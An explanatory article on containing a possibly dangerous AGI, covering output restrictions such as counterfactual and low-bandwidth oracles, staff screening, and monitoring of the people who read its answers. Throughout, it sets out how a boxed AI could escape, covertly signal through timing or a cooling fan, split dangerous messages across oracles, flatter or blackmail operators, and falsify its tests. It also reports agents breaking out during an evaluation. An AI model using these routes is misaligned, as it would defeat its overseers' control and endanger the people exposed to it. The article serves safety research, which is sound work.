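# Containing a dangerous AGI: restricting its outputs, screening who sees them and monitoring those people afterwards

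## Containment and the people around the system

In AI safety, containment (also called boxing or confinement) means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators have authorised. It matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, because developers may finish such a system before they have good reason to trust it. For example, a laboratory might build a system that may be an AGI and get ambiguous results from its safety tests. The staff therefore run it in a locked building on computers with no network connection, but they also want it to suggest drugs for a disease nobody can treat. Ten people read its answers: two engineers who type in the questions, six chemists who judge the replies, and two managers who decide what the laboratory does next.

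Now suppose the locks and the software hold perfectly. The system can still affect the world, through those ten people. They go home in the evening, write papers, sit on committees and order equipment, and the managers could have someone plug in a network cable tomorrow. What the system writes will change what they believe. That is the whole reason for letting it write anything, so the laboratory can't fix the problem by telling its staff to take no notice. (It could forbid anyone to read the answers, and would then own a very expensive heater.)

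The laboratory also cannot put the question off until it has finished testing, because somebody has to read the test results. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by the computer scientists James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy, starts by observing that a careful team will want to test an AGI before using it, and that the testing may itself be unsafe. Many goals would give such a system a reason to tamper with its tests or to talk its operators into something dangerous.

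The laboratory's system is an oracle, meaning an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Each of the ten readers is an exposed person, and so is anyone who hears the system's ideas from them, such as the chemist's husband, who gets a clever argument over dinner, or the conference audience that hears it a month later. Because of this onward exposure, the laboratory may not know everyone who is exposed, even if it knows who its readers are. The two managers are also gatekeepers, people with the power to release the system or loosen its restrictions. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* includes such a person in its definition of an AI box, a computer system cut off from everything except limited communication with a "human liaison", and identifies that liaison as the person an AGI would most likely persuade to free it. Security specialists call this method social engineering,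 which is getting past a safeguard by manipulating the people who operate it. The usual example is a stranger on the telephone who claims to be from the IT department, but here the manipulator would be the contained system itself.

The laboratory has three measures to reach for, and they come into play at different times.

Before anyone reads the system's output, the laboratory can restrict its amount, form or subject. For example, it might accept only the name of a molecule and a number estimating how well the molecule works. Limits on amount and form are meant to make manipulation harder, because an argument, a threat or a tempting offer takes more words than a molecule's name. Limits on subject are meant to stop the system from revealing knowledge that nobody in the building should have.

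In access screening, the laboratory checks people before they may operate the system or see its outputs. It turns away those who seem easy to bribe, frighten or flatter, and those who might steal what they learn. It also limits how many people see the outputs, so each later safeguard takes less work.

Follow-up monitoring is meant to catch any influence that got past the earlier safeguards. For months or years after the ten readers have seen the outputs, somebody watches them for signs that the system has influenced them. If a previously cautious chemist begins to press for a network connection, a monitor would want to know why. She may have good reasons. Useful and manipulative answers both change what a person thinks and does, and the changes can look much alike from outside. Anyone who studies the transcripts to find out what moved her also becomes an exposed person. Babcock, Kramar and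 Yampolskiy (2017) touch on a version of this problem in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, where they suggest that an intrusion alarm might need to censor the details of what set it off.

### Escape, influence and misuse

The word "escape" covers at least three different dangers, though people who discuss containment often treat them as one. A measure that works well against one danger may do nothing about another.

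Vetting the chemists would not stop the system from escaping through computers. It might find a flaw in the software that holds it, copy itself to another machine and carry on from there without human help. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known software flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at (tools that wall off a program from the rest of the machine) had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. Disconnecting the computers from the internet helps, but they point out that it does not protect the tests, the monitoring equipment or the hardware from tampering. Systems much less capable than the ones they had in mind already pose this danger. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI got onto the internet during an evaluation and attacked another company.

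The system might instead influence people who then act for it, knowingly or not. Babcock and colleagues mention an employee who deliberately releases an AGI out of ideology, and they expect a persuasive system to be able to make compelling offers or threats. People might also free the system unknowingly, because the action required can look harmless. A cleaner or an electrician, for example, may not see why plugging in a particular device should matter. The system could also steer the laboratory while still contained, if the two managers followed its advice for a year on whom to hire, what to research and which safeguards are a waste of money.

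People can also misuse true and useful answers, even if the system behaves well. For example, a chemist could ask which compounds to avoid because they are toxic, receive a correct list, and sell it to somebody who wants a poison. Follow-up monitoring for signs of manipulation would find none, because nobody manipulated her. She is an insider, meaning a person with authorised access who could misuse it. Outsiders may also try to get such information. Babcock and colleagues think that a laboratory with a working AGI prototype would be likely to attract espionage.

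It is easy to adopt a measure that protects against one of these dangers and claim that it protects against another. Limiting every answer to yes or no leaves very little room for persuasion, but it does much less to prevent misuse, since "yes" in reply to "will this compound work?" may be the entire secret. Likewise, a background check that turns up debts and undeclared foreign contacts is aimed at people who might sell information. It may not identify people whom a machine could persuade, and there's no obvious reason to expect the two groups to overlap much. Even success at alignment, in the sense of a system that means no harm to anyone, would remove only the first two dangers and would not reduce the risk of misuse.

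### From sealed laboratories to the confinement problem

The idea of confining a powerful machine and using what it produces is about forty years old. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced general readers to molecular nanotechnology, suggested there that people might confine machines of more than human ability so as to study their outputs and use them safely. His main worry in the book was a different machine, the assembler, which would build objects molecule by molecule and might be able to copy itself. He proposed a similar solution for it. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes this as a "limited assembler system", in which the public gets approved products and assemblers that cannot copy themselves, but not the dangerous machinery.

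That works for goods such as running shoes, one of Foresight's examples of approved products, because even an advanced shoe cannot persuade its owner to release the machine. Text from a machine cleverer than its reader conceivably could, so the laboratory cannot assume that an answer is harmless merely because the machine stayed contained.

The philosopher David Chalmers met the same difficulty when discussing the "singularity", a rapid run of improvement in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones, which do the same in turn. In a 2009 talk, reported in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed letting this happen inside simulated worlds that people create and watch. He thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to machines more intelligent than people, and also the safest, because the whole process could run without affecting our world. One of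 his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people out of their simulation.

By the time Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he was much less hopeful that a simulated world could be perfectly sealed. He reasoned that such a world must have some effect on us to be of any use or interest. At the very least, somebody has to look at it, which lets out information that affects the person looking. He added that its builders would presumably keep some way to give the systems inside greater access to our world, so whether those systems got out would depend on a human decision. A system that knew about its makers could influence that decision by telling them, perhaps truthfully, about the diseases it would cure and the people who would die while they hesitated.

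The argument is strong, but it shows only that the leak can never be zero, which doesn't mean that every leak is enough to do harm. Someone who watches a simulated world whose inhabitants have never heard of humans is surely in less danger than someone who talks to an oracle every day. Nearly all later proposals for restricting outputs depend on some leaks being harmless.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to turn Chalmers's image into a problem that computer scientists could work on. He borrowed the name "confinement problem" from computer security, where it had long meant stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. In his version, the task is to keep an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside only if the people confining it have authorised the exchange. This covers ordinary channels, such as a screen, and covert ones, which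 nobody intended for communication. *The AI containment problem*, his later essay for general readers, gives the example of a system that uses its processor's cooling fan to send a signal in Morse code.

The definition is useful because it tells an engineer what would count as a failure. In the laboratory, however, the managers authorised both the screen and the chemists who read it. If an answer on that screen persuades a chemist to do something disastrous, the information travelled by an approved route, and on a strict reading the confinement held. A laboratory could therefore solve the confinement problem as Yampolskiy states it and still lose control of what the system causes through its readers, unless it is also careful about what it authorises and whom it allows to read the answers.

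In his paper, Yampolskiy proposes confinement as a way to delay harm, and he never claimed it would last. The hope in the essay is to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had already called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in 1993. Babcock and colleagues also think it is no long-term solution, and treat it as a tool for building systems that wouldn't need it. Such systems would learn what people value and help their developers find and fix their faults, or at least not resist. On that view, the ten readers are there to find out whether anyone can trust the system, as well as to obtain drugs from it. Containment has to last only until they find out, but nobody knows how long that will take.

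### Light, medium and heavy containment

In his early work, Yampolskiy assumed that the contained system was superintelligent, so only the strictest measures seemed worth discussing. Babcock and colleagues thought this left out most of the people who would need to use containment, who are researchers with deadlines to meet and doubts that they have built anything dangerous. They therefore sorted measures into three levels, largely by how much each burdens the people who must work under it.

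Light containment, such as a software sandbox that confines a program to a short list of permitted operations, takes some time to set up, but researchers hardly notice it afterwards. Babcock and colleagues doubt that it would hold a superintelligence. They recommend it mainly to groups that do not yet have an AGI, to keep an unexpectedly capable system from escaping before its makers realise what they have built.

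Under medium containment, researchers who know that they may be dealing with a human-level system accept stricter measures, provided that the costs stay within the same order of magnitude as those of ordinary work. One such measure is to prevent the system from accumulating information about its researchers from one run to the next. The system then cannot spend six months learning what a chemist is proud of and what she is afraid of. However, she must explain again in each run what the group tried in spring and why it failed, and nobody can study how the system behaves towards people it has come to know.

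Babcock and colleagues would like to withhold personal details about the staff from the system, along with books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship. But if the system is meant to learn what people value, it needs a good deal of information about people, and that same information would help it manipulate them. The researchers hope that some subset might be enough for value learning but too little for manipulation. They don't know of one, and they expect the needs of value learning to weaken any defence that relies on hiding information.

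Heavy containment is for a system that may be able to exploit any theoretically possible weakness, so the developers need strong theoretical reasons to think the containment will hold. One example is to allow only a small number of yes-or-no answers. This severely handicaps the six chemists, who can ask whether a compound binds to its target but not why. They also cannot ask for a compound that none of them has thought of, which is presumably what they wanted a superhuman chemist for. *The AGI Containment Problem* had already argued that restricting a system to multiple-choice answers hampers research. Babcock and colleagues add that, in a race between developers, anyone who adopted heavy containment would fall behind, so it will "likely be out of bounds".

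The scheme is sensible, but a laboratory picks its level according to what it believes about its system, and those beliefs come partly from tests that a capable system might have reasons to falsify. If the laboratory guesses too low, it ends up with an AGI contained only by a sandbox. If it guesses too high, staff who find the safeguards unbearable tend to get round them. Babcock and colleagues worry that a researcher will break something critical to security in order to escape a limitation, or that developers will switch off an alarm after too many false alerts. The burden on staff is therefore a matter of security as well as convenience, because the strictest regime is the safest only if they keep to it for as long as the work lasts.

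The 2017 guidelines are brief and rather ambivalent about the people around the system. Most research on human error in security deals with employees spread across a large company. Only a handful of people need to deal directly with an AGI, so the laboratory can screen and train each of them carefully, which Babcock and colleagues think makes the problem easier. But they also note that these people could face "extremely clever trickery". They had reason to think the human side was difficult from informal games in which one person plays the boxed AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. As of 2017, they knew of no work on countermeasures.

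## Proposals for restricting what the system can say

A laboratory that cannot rely on its staff to resist clever arguments can try to keep those arguments from reaching them. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out rules for this in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They advise people to ask an oracle narrow questions, avoid long conversations with it, and publish their questions in advance and vote on them. They also advise preferring answers that people can check and whose effects they can reverse.

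In the laboratory with the ten readers, a chemist would have to submit "Does compound 41 bind to its target?" some weeks ahead, and her colleagues could vote down a question about nerve gas before anyone asked it. The vote therefore gives some protection against misuse, which limits on the length of answers do little to prevent. But it works only if the voters can recognize how an answer could be misused. A question about why a certain class of drugs damages nerves may look like ordinary toxicology to all of them, and the answer might still help a poisoner.

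The question about compound 41 also does well on the rule about checking and reversing, since the chemists can test the compound themselves and discard it if it doesn't bind. Advice about which safeguards the laboratory could drop does much worse, because nobody can easily check it and the damage may be permanent by the time anyone notices.

Checking every answer would take a lot of work, so a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, suggests checking a random sample. People would ask only questions that they could solve themselves given enough time. They would choose the sample after the system had answered, because a system that could guess which answers people would test might be honest only in those. They would then test the chosen answers exhaustively. In the paper's example, if a sample of a thousand answers were all correct, the laboratory could be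 about 95% confident that no more than 3 in every 1,000 answers were wrong. That would be reassuring if the system made mistakes at random, but much less so if it would lie only in the rare answer that could get it released.

### How much a narrow channel can carry

A stricter measure limits the form of the answers, for example to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". How much could a system communicate that way?

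A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. One choice among three answers carries at most log₂(3) bits, or about 1.58. Twenty such answers can carry up to about 32 bits, enough to pick out one of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, messages.

At eight bits per character, the usual size in computer text, 32 bits is four letters. That is surely too little to persuade anyone of anything, but it may be enough to signal someone who already knows the code, such as another machine that sees the answers after the laboratory publishes them. The count also includes only the answers themselves. If the system can choose in which second of a minute it replies, the delay carries another log₂(60), or about 5.9 bits, nearly four times as much as the answer. A laboratory that limits its oracle to three possible words should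 therefore also release each answer at a fixed time.

More informative answers let the system convey more bits at a time. A probability given to three figures has roughly a thousand possible values, so it carries about 10 bits, about as much as six three-way answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* counts this as an added risk, but notes that people may then need fewer follow-up questions. The chemists face the same tradeoff when they want the name of a molecule. Identifying one in a catalogue of a million takes about 20 bits, whether the system names it at once or answers twenty yes-or-no questions. Splitting up the answer slows the system down and gives people a chance to stop partway, but the full answer still carries the same number of bits.

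Resetting the system after each answer is meant to keep it from spreading a plan across several answers. The laboratory restores the system to its original state, so the twentieth answer comes from a system with no memory of the other nineteen. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks resets above two other ways of limiting what an oracle knows: running it inside several layers of simulated computers and restricting the information it receives. Restricting the input comes last because a superintelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question, and people would have no way to know how much they had given away. The same problem weakens the reset. If a chemist begins the twentieth question with "Given that compound 41 binds but damages the liver", the system learns what happened in several of the earlier runs.

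The paper concedes that even a system that sends no hidden message can use the content of its answers to steer people and push human development in a direction it chooses. Those answers could all be true. Suppose thirty compounds would cure the disease and the chemists ask for one. The system can truthfully name the one whose manufacture requires a lot of new computing equipment. To steer people this way, it needs several acceptable answers to choose from. If the chemists ask only whether compound 41 binds, it has one true answer and little room to steer, unless it can answer "undetermined" without being caught. Narrow questions therefore protect people from true but selective answers better than short answers do.

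### Answering as if nobody will read

The companion paper distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivational control, which changes what it is trying to do. According to the paper, further study will probably improve motivational control more than capability control, because people already have a good idea of how to build walls. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) addressed motive in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

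They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its available outputs would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then choose that output. The laboratory could remove this incentive by switching the oracle off, with no reward, before anybody reads the answer, but then the oracle would also have no reason to answer correctly.

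Their "counterfactual oracle" gets its reward in a small fraction of cases, chosen at random, in which nobody ever reads the answer. They call such a case an erasure. An automated system records the hidden answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer against the outcome. In all other cases the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

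R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity that people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, S is the score, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

The oracle must score best, on average, when it honestly reports its expectation. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², meets this requirement. Suppose the oracle thinks that either 40 or 60 patients in a trial will recover, with equal probability, so its expectation is 50. If it answers 50, it is off by 10 either way and loses 100 points. If it answers 40, it loses nothing half the time and 400 points the other half, or 200 on average.

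Because I is zero whenever somebody reads the answer, the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody does, and an unread answer cannot influence the patients, the doctors or the managers. Its best answer is therefore the number of recoveries it would expect if nobody saw the forecast, and it earns nothing by being persuasive. Since the design's safety comes from giving the oracle no motive to manipulate readers, the laboratory does not have to keep the answers short. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow many questions at once, with the scores added together.

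When an erasure occurs, the laboratory must run the trial without having seen the forecast, because the automated system needs the result to score it. The method therefore fails if the laboratory would run only trials that the oracle recommends. The staff also must not put the same question to a second oracle after losing the first answer. The first oracle might anticipate this, and would then be predicting a world in which people do read a forecast. Questions are also limited to things that the staff can specify exactly and a machine can measure, which rules out most requests for an explanation.

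Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the idea with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased, the company earned a fixed amount. When people read the forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit, because investors and customers reacted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if the forecast was erased earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts and stayed well above zero for those people read, as expected, because the network was designed to predict profits in a world where nobody read its forecasts.

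In the same example, an oracle rewarded for accuracy in the world where people read its forecast could make that forecast come true. If it forecast 10.5 for the company, the company would earn 4.2 plus 6.3, which is exactly 10.5, and the oracle would get a perfect score. The experiment does not test safety, however, because a network with 128 hidden neurons could not persuade anyone to release it.

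When a forecast is a warning, people want to stop it from coming true. If the oracle predicts that a compound will poison forty patients, the chemists hope to withdraw it before it poisons anyone. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. The system would always plan as if nobody would read its answer, without anyone having to discard real answers. The laboratory would then depend on the system planning only from that imagined world.

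The counterfactual oracle deals with manipulation better than any limit on length, provided that the automated judge is itself safe from manipulation, a condition Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge, and that the oracle cares only about this reward. They are pessimistic about the oracle's intelligence but rather optimistic about its motives, because they model it as wanting exactly the reward its designers wrote down. If training had left it with some other goal that release would serve, the zero in the formula would not restrain it, and the laboratory would be reading its long answers.

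### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", is closer to the three-way answer. It picks from a list that people have drawn up in advance and believe to be safe. For example, the chemists might list 32 compounds and ask which will do best in tests. If the chosen compound ranks r-th out of n in the tests, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best compound and 0 for the worst.

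For questions with more open-ended answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They offer no way to measure that length, and it presumably depends on the reader, since a manager who already wants to connect the system to the internet may need only a "yes" to do it.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one gets its reward in a world where people read its answer and act on it. If the chemists have money to develop only one of the 32 compounds, the one the oracle names will get the money, the staff and the clinical trial. It may succeed for that reason, in which case the oracle would be deciding the outcome more than predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a similar case, in which people ask which research project to fund. They propose funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random,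 then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its own choice did. That helps people judge the advice, but it requires them to fund a second project that nobody had any particular reason to choose.

The oracle must also seek reward only for the question it is answering. An oracle that tried to maximize its total reward over many questions could give answers that are safe one at a time and dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem. Otherwise, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and rely on the other to supply the rest.

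This is a serious restriction for the chemists. The first 5 bits might narrow 1,024 compounds to a group of 32. To confirm that the best compound is in that group, they would have to test all 1,024, which is the work they wanted the oracle to save them.

### Shutting the operator in with the system

A different proposal would let a person read long arguments and reply to them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes putting the computer and its operator together in a sealed room. The system, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the system gets zero reward for the remaining steps.

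BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator walks out, and by then all of that episode's rewards are fixed. So even if it had an exact plan for taking over the world, carrying it out would earn no extra reward. The operator gives the rewards so that the system can attempt work that no program can yet score, such as a research plan. Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator as a safety measure.

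The argument requires that no information leave the room while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass room inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in a vacuum layer rises unexpectedly, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up, killing the operator. They put his occupational risk well below a coal miner's. They also consider whether he could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, and conclude that he blocks too few, about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build the apparatus.

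The room alone does not guarantee that the system will ignore the outside world, because the system acts on what it believes about the room. The computer stores each reward in its memory. The system might come to believe that it should maximise the stored number, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process after he leaves that would alter that number. It would then have a strong incentive to influence the outside world.

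To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues penalise explanations of the world that use a lot of memory during an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Ten extra units reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024 if β is one half, and by a factor of ten billion if β is one tenth. Keeping track of only the room should take less memory than also keeping track of everything outside it. The penalty therefore favours explanations in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. A system that believes such an explanation sees no advantage in influencing the outside world.

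They then prove that from some episode onwards the system always plans with a harmless explanation of this kind, with a probability that approaches one as β approaches zero. They also prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions while it is learning.

The proof of safety depends on several assumptions. One is that the true description of the world is among those the system considers. This requires the system to consider so many descriptions that nobody can run the algorithm, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable". Another is that nobody has tampered with the computer. A third is that any sufficiently accurate description that gives the system a reason to influence the outside world uses more memory than the true one. To support this third assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks,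 from balancing a pole to making a robot walk, and found that successful programs tended to use more memory on larger tasks. They do not claim that this settles the question, and the programs they tested were far simpler than a system that can reason about the people containing it.

The theorem also doesn't establish when the system will settle on a harmless explanation, so a chemist in the room for the fifth episode has no guarantee that it has done so. For that early period Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the system to learn quickly that its rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. The later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), does not close this gap. The argument is plausible for a system that starts out ignorant, as BoMAI does,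 but it would be much weaker for one that had already learned from a large body of human writing, since that system would know a good deal about the outside world before its first episode.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the system could still affect the operator. The design removes its reason to use him against the outside world, but he also types in the reward, so the system has a strong reason to influence him while the door is shut. It might flatter him, frighten him or win his friendship to get a higher reward. Those effects, and whatever he has come to believe, stay with him when he leaves the room, even though the system has no further use for them.

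Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, which will be correct only insofar as he can recognise a correct answer. They do not consider this dangerous in their sense, because people could find the errors and try again, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the previous proposal. That seems reasonable for a research plan, but if the proposal is a drug, people may discover the error through its effects on patients.

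The system might also blackmail the operator by threatening to harm the outside world unless he gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through him, "knowingly or unknowingly", and that he could prevent this by doing nothing once he is outside. They add that global catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat it could make. Their reply works best when the operator understands the threat, because he cannot refuse to do something he does not know he is doing. And if he did nothing after each episode, the laboratory would gain nothing from sending him in.

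### The price in usefulness

As Chalmers noted, a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless, so the chemists need to know how much usefulness they would lose for each gain in safety. The loss depends on what they ask the system for.

If a laboratory wants to know which of its own compounds to test first, it loses little by restricting the system to a fixed list of answers. The laboratory already trusts every item on the list, the answer takes a few bits, and staff can check it at the bench. The counterfactual oracle is better suited to forecasting how a thousand compounds would do in trials, since it can give a thousand numbers with no incentive to manipulate anyone. The laboratory must be prepared to run those trials without the forecast when an erasure occurs, and that could cost far more than the computer.

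Neither design helps much with a drug that nobody has thought of, because nobody can list an unknown molecule in advance or have a machine score the reasons it should work. The sealed room would allow the system to propose and explain such a drug, but it relies on a proof about an algorithm that nobody can run.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that an oracle is a better goal than a system that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an independent system to follow their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That makes the designers' task easier, since they don't have to describe everything that people care about. But the oracle would serve any of those groups equally well, so people would still have to decide who could ask it questions. And if chemists insist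 that the oracle explain a new drug it has designed, one of them will have to read several pages that it wrote to convince her.

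## Proposals for screening staff and following up those exposed

The laboratory can choose which chemist reads those pages. As Babcock and colleagues noted, it has only a handful of readers to screen and train, but those few receive all of the system's attempts at persuasion. The laboratory therefore has to worry that even its most carefully chosen chemist will face a better arguer than anyone has ever met.

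Cutting the number of readers from ten to two would strengthen both screening and follow-up. The laboratory could spend five times as much on choosing each reader, and fewer people would carry the system's ideas out of the laboratory. But each reader would see five times as much of the output, and fewer colleagues would be there to notice if one of them changed. Babcock and colleagues also mention a more ordinary problem, that the stress of high stakes leads people to make mistakes.

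### What screening selects for

Screening for sensitive jobs usually looks for loyalty, emotional stability and freedom from sources of pressure, such as large debts or a secret that somebody could use for blackmail. These traits are also useful in people who read an AGI's outputs, because someone without debts is harder to bribe and someone who stays calm is harder to frighten.

But the system may find pressures that no background check covers. Suppose a chemist has sound finances and a daughter with the disease that the laboratory is trying to cure. If the system offers a treatment in exchange for a network connection, nothing in her file predicts what she will do. If she comes to believe that releasing the system is best for the laboratory and its patients, even her loyalty gives her a reason to help it.

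Screening also has to predict how people will behave in a situation they have never been in. The US National Research Council faced this problem in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the use of lie detectors on job applicants and government staff. It found that nobody had stated a plausible theory connecting past behaviour, such as drug use, with later behaviour of a different kind, such as revealing secrets. Predicting who will give in to a machine's arguments is harder still, and Babcock and colleagues offer no evidence that any kind of vetting can do it.

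Experts may not be able to spot a bad argument even in their own field. In *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, a writer with a background in machine learning had o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, produce deceptive arguments about that field. The writer could not find the flaw in them, despite knowing that there was one and having a hint about which step contained it. This is one person's anecdote, and the topic was in a part of the field the writer didn't know well. But a chemist reading about a drug nobody has thought of will also be in unfamiliar territory, and the system will be much more capable than o3-mini-high. She can at least test the compound, whereas she has no similar test for an argument about safeguards.

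The laboratory may also not want people who resist good arguments. A chemist whom nothing can convince would reject the best drug candidates along with the worst, which would make consulting the system pointless. The laboratory needs someone who will change her mind about a molecule when the evidence is good, but who won't connect the system to the internet even if she becomes convinced that she should. Her refusal would depend more on keeping a promise after the reasons for it have stopped seeming good than on being hard to persuade.

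The laboratory could try to test for that with drills. Somebody in another building could secretly take the system's place for a day and offer the chemist a strong reason to break a rule. She should report the attempt whether she thinks it is a drill or real. But passing the drill shows only that she can withstand a human persuader. The laboratory would have to expose her to the system to find out whether she can withstand it, and the drill was meant to help decide whether to expose her.

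### Sharing the decision

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) lists protections against manipulation that depend less on finding exceptional people. No single person may release the system, and only a group may discuss its communications. Turchin compares this to aviation, where pilots typically make several mistakes an hour but accidents happen only about once in a million flights, because the second pilot and other layers of protection catch the mistakes.

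The comparison with pilots is somewhat too favourable, because two pilots rarely make the same slip at the same moment, while an argument that works on one manager may well work on the other. Suppose the system's best argument has a 10% chance of convincing each manager. If their reactions are independent, it has a 1% chance of convincing both. If they would accept it for the same reasons, the chance is close to 10%, and the second manager adds very little protection. The laboratory therefore gains most from managers who differ in training, temperament and what they hope to get out of the system.

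Adding gatekeepers also makes it more likely that the system will convince at least one of them. With five gatekeepers, each with an independent 10% chance of being convinced, the chance that the system convinces all five falls to 0.001%, but the chance that it convinces at least one rises to 41%. That person cannot authorise a release alone, but she can try to persuade the other four or connect the system herself without authorisation. Requiring everyone's authorisation therefore does little unless releasing the system physically requires several people.

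Turchin would also have a second person supervise each operator, as flight controllers on the ground supervise pilots. Babcock and colleagues similarly propose supervisors outside the project who watch in real time and face varied drills. The drills seem important because a supervisor may stop paying attention after watching two years of uneventful chemistry work. It is less clear what the supervisor should watch. Reading the outputs would expose him to them too, but if he watches only the operator, he may see her skip a step without understanding why.

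An obvious extension is to ensure that nobody who reads the system's answers can release it. The six chemists could read the answers, while only the two managers, who would not see them, could release the system. But the managers would still have to decide whether to believe the chemists, who would naturally repeat the most convincing things they had read.

Turchin also proposes delays between messages, and before an operator acts on one, so that people can think about whether what they read makes sense. Delays should work well against appeals to urgency, but they are much less useful against an argument that still looks good after the wait. For example, if the system claims that patients will die unless someone connects it by Friday, a fixed two-week wait gives everyone time to check the claim, or at least to notice that they feel rushed.

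Turchin also proposes that any attempt to manipulate someone into opening the box should shut the system down at once. He notes that in the informal games where one person plays a boxed AI, everybody knows that it wants to get out, so the attempt itself could trigger the shutdown. In the film *Ex Machina*, by contrast, the machine makes a young man fall in love with her, and nobody understands her aim until too late. The rule works much better when the manipulation is obvious, but a capable system would presumably hide it.

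Like Babcock and colleagues, he would protect the operators' personal details to make such a courtship harder. But the chemist reveals some of hers whenever she types, because the system can learn from her questions what she knows, how she writes and roughly when she goes home.

Others discussing containment online suggest rotating staff in shifts, so that no one spends long with the system. If the work takes 2,000 hours of reading a year, two people could do 1,000 hours each, or twenty could do 100 each. Using twenty is better if manipulating someone takes many hours of contact, particularly if the laboratory also resets the system's memory. But if a single well-made message is enough, two is better because the system has fewer people to try it on. Rotation also loses part of the advantage that Babcock and colleagues started from, since the laboratory has to find and train twenty exceptional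 people.

Finally, Turchin proposes that software should monitor the operators for drowsiness, illegal access to data, certain keywords and changes in emotion, much as an autopilot catches some of a pilot's errors. Changes in emotion are harder to interpret than illegal access, because a chemist who has just found a promising drug will also be excited. Turchin admits that surveillance of staff in high-security institutions has had prominent failures, and names Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists secret US intelligence documents in 2013.

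The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* also consider people outside the laboratory, and treat publishing an output as a much bigger risk than showing it to developers. They rank outputs by how much control the system has over them. A record of the processor's temperature is safer than an essay, because the system controls it less directly. An answer that the system optimised for a known purpose other than persuasion is safer than one written for an unknown purpose. Under these rules, the laboratory might publish its own test results for compound 41 and keep the system's explanation in a locked cabinet. The drawback is that outside chemists, who might have spotted a mistake in the explanation, would never see it.

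### A programme for the years afterwards

These measures apply mainly while someone is working with the system, and very little published work deals with what should happen afterwards. Turchin's list covers operators on duty and sets no period of observation after they leave. In online discussions, people have suggested in passing removing anyone who seems to have changed sides and keeping staff under psychological supervision. No containment proposal seems to describe a full follow-up programme, so anyone designing one would have to infer most of the steps from the dangers, and from how security offices keep records and public health workers trace infections.

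The programme would begin with a register of who read what, and when. This is an inference, though a laboratory that controls who sees which outputs needs a similar record anyway. The register should list individual outputs, because a person who saw only the words "compound 41" ran much less risk than one who read twenty pages of reasoning. It should also include people who are easily overlooked, such as an engineer who opens a log after an alarm. Turchin warns that even a switched-off system may be dangerous, because its escape plan could include people studying its logs to find out what went wrong. If somebody later discovers that an answer was manipulative, the laboratory can use the register to find everyone who saw it.

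Before their first session, readers would also record their opinions on matters where the system might want to influence them, such as how likely the system is to be safe and which safeguards they would drop. This step is also inferred. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether the system had made a chemist bold or the chemist was bold already. The laboratory would have to keep the answers from the system, which could otherwise work out how far to push each person without attracting attention.

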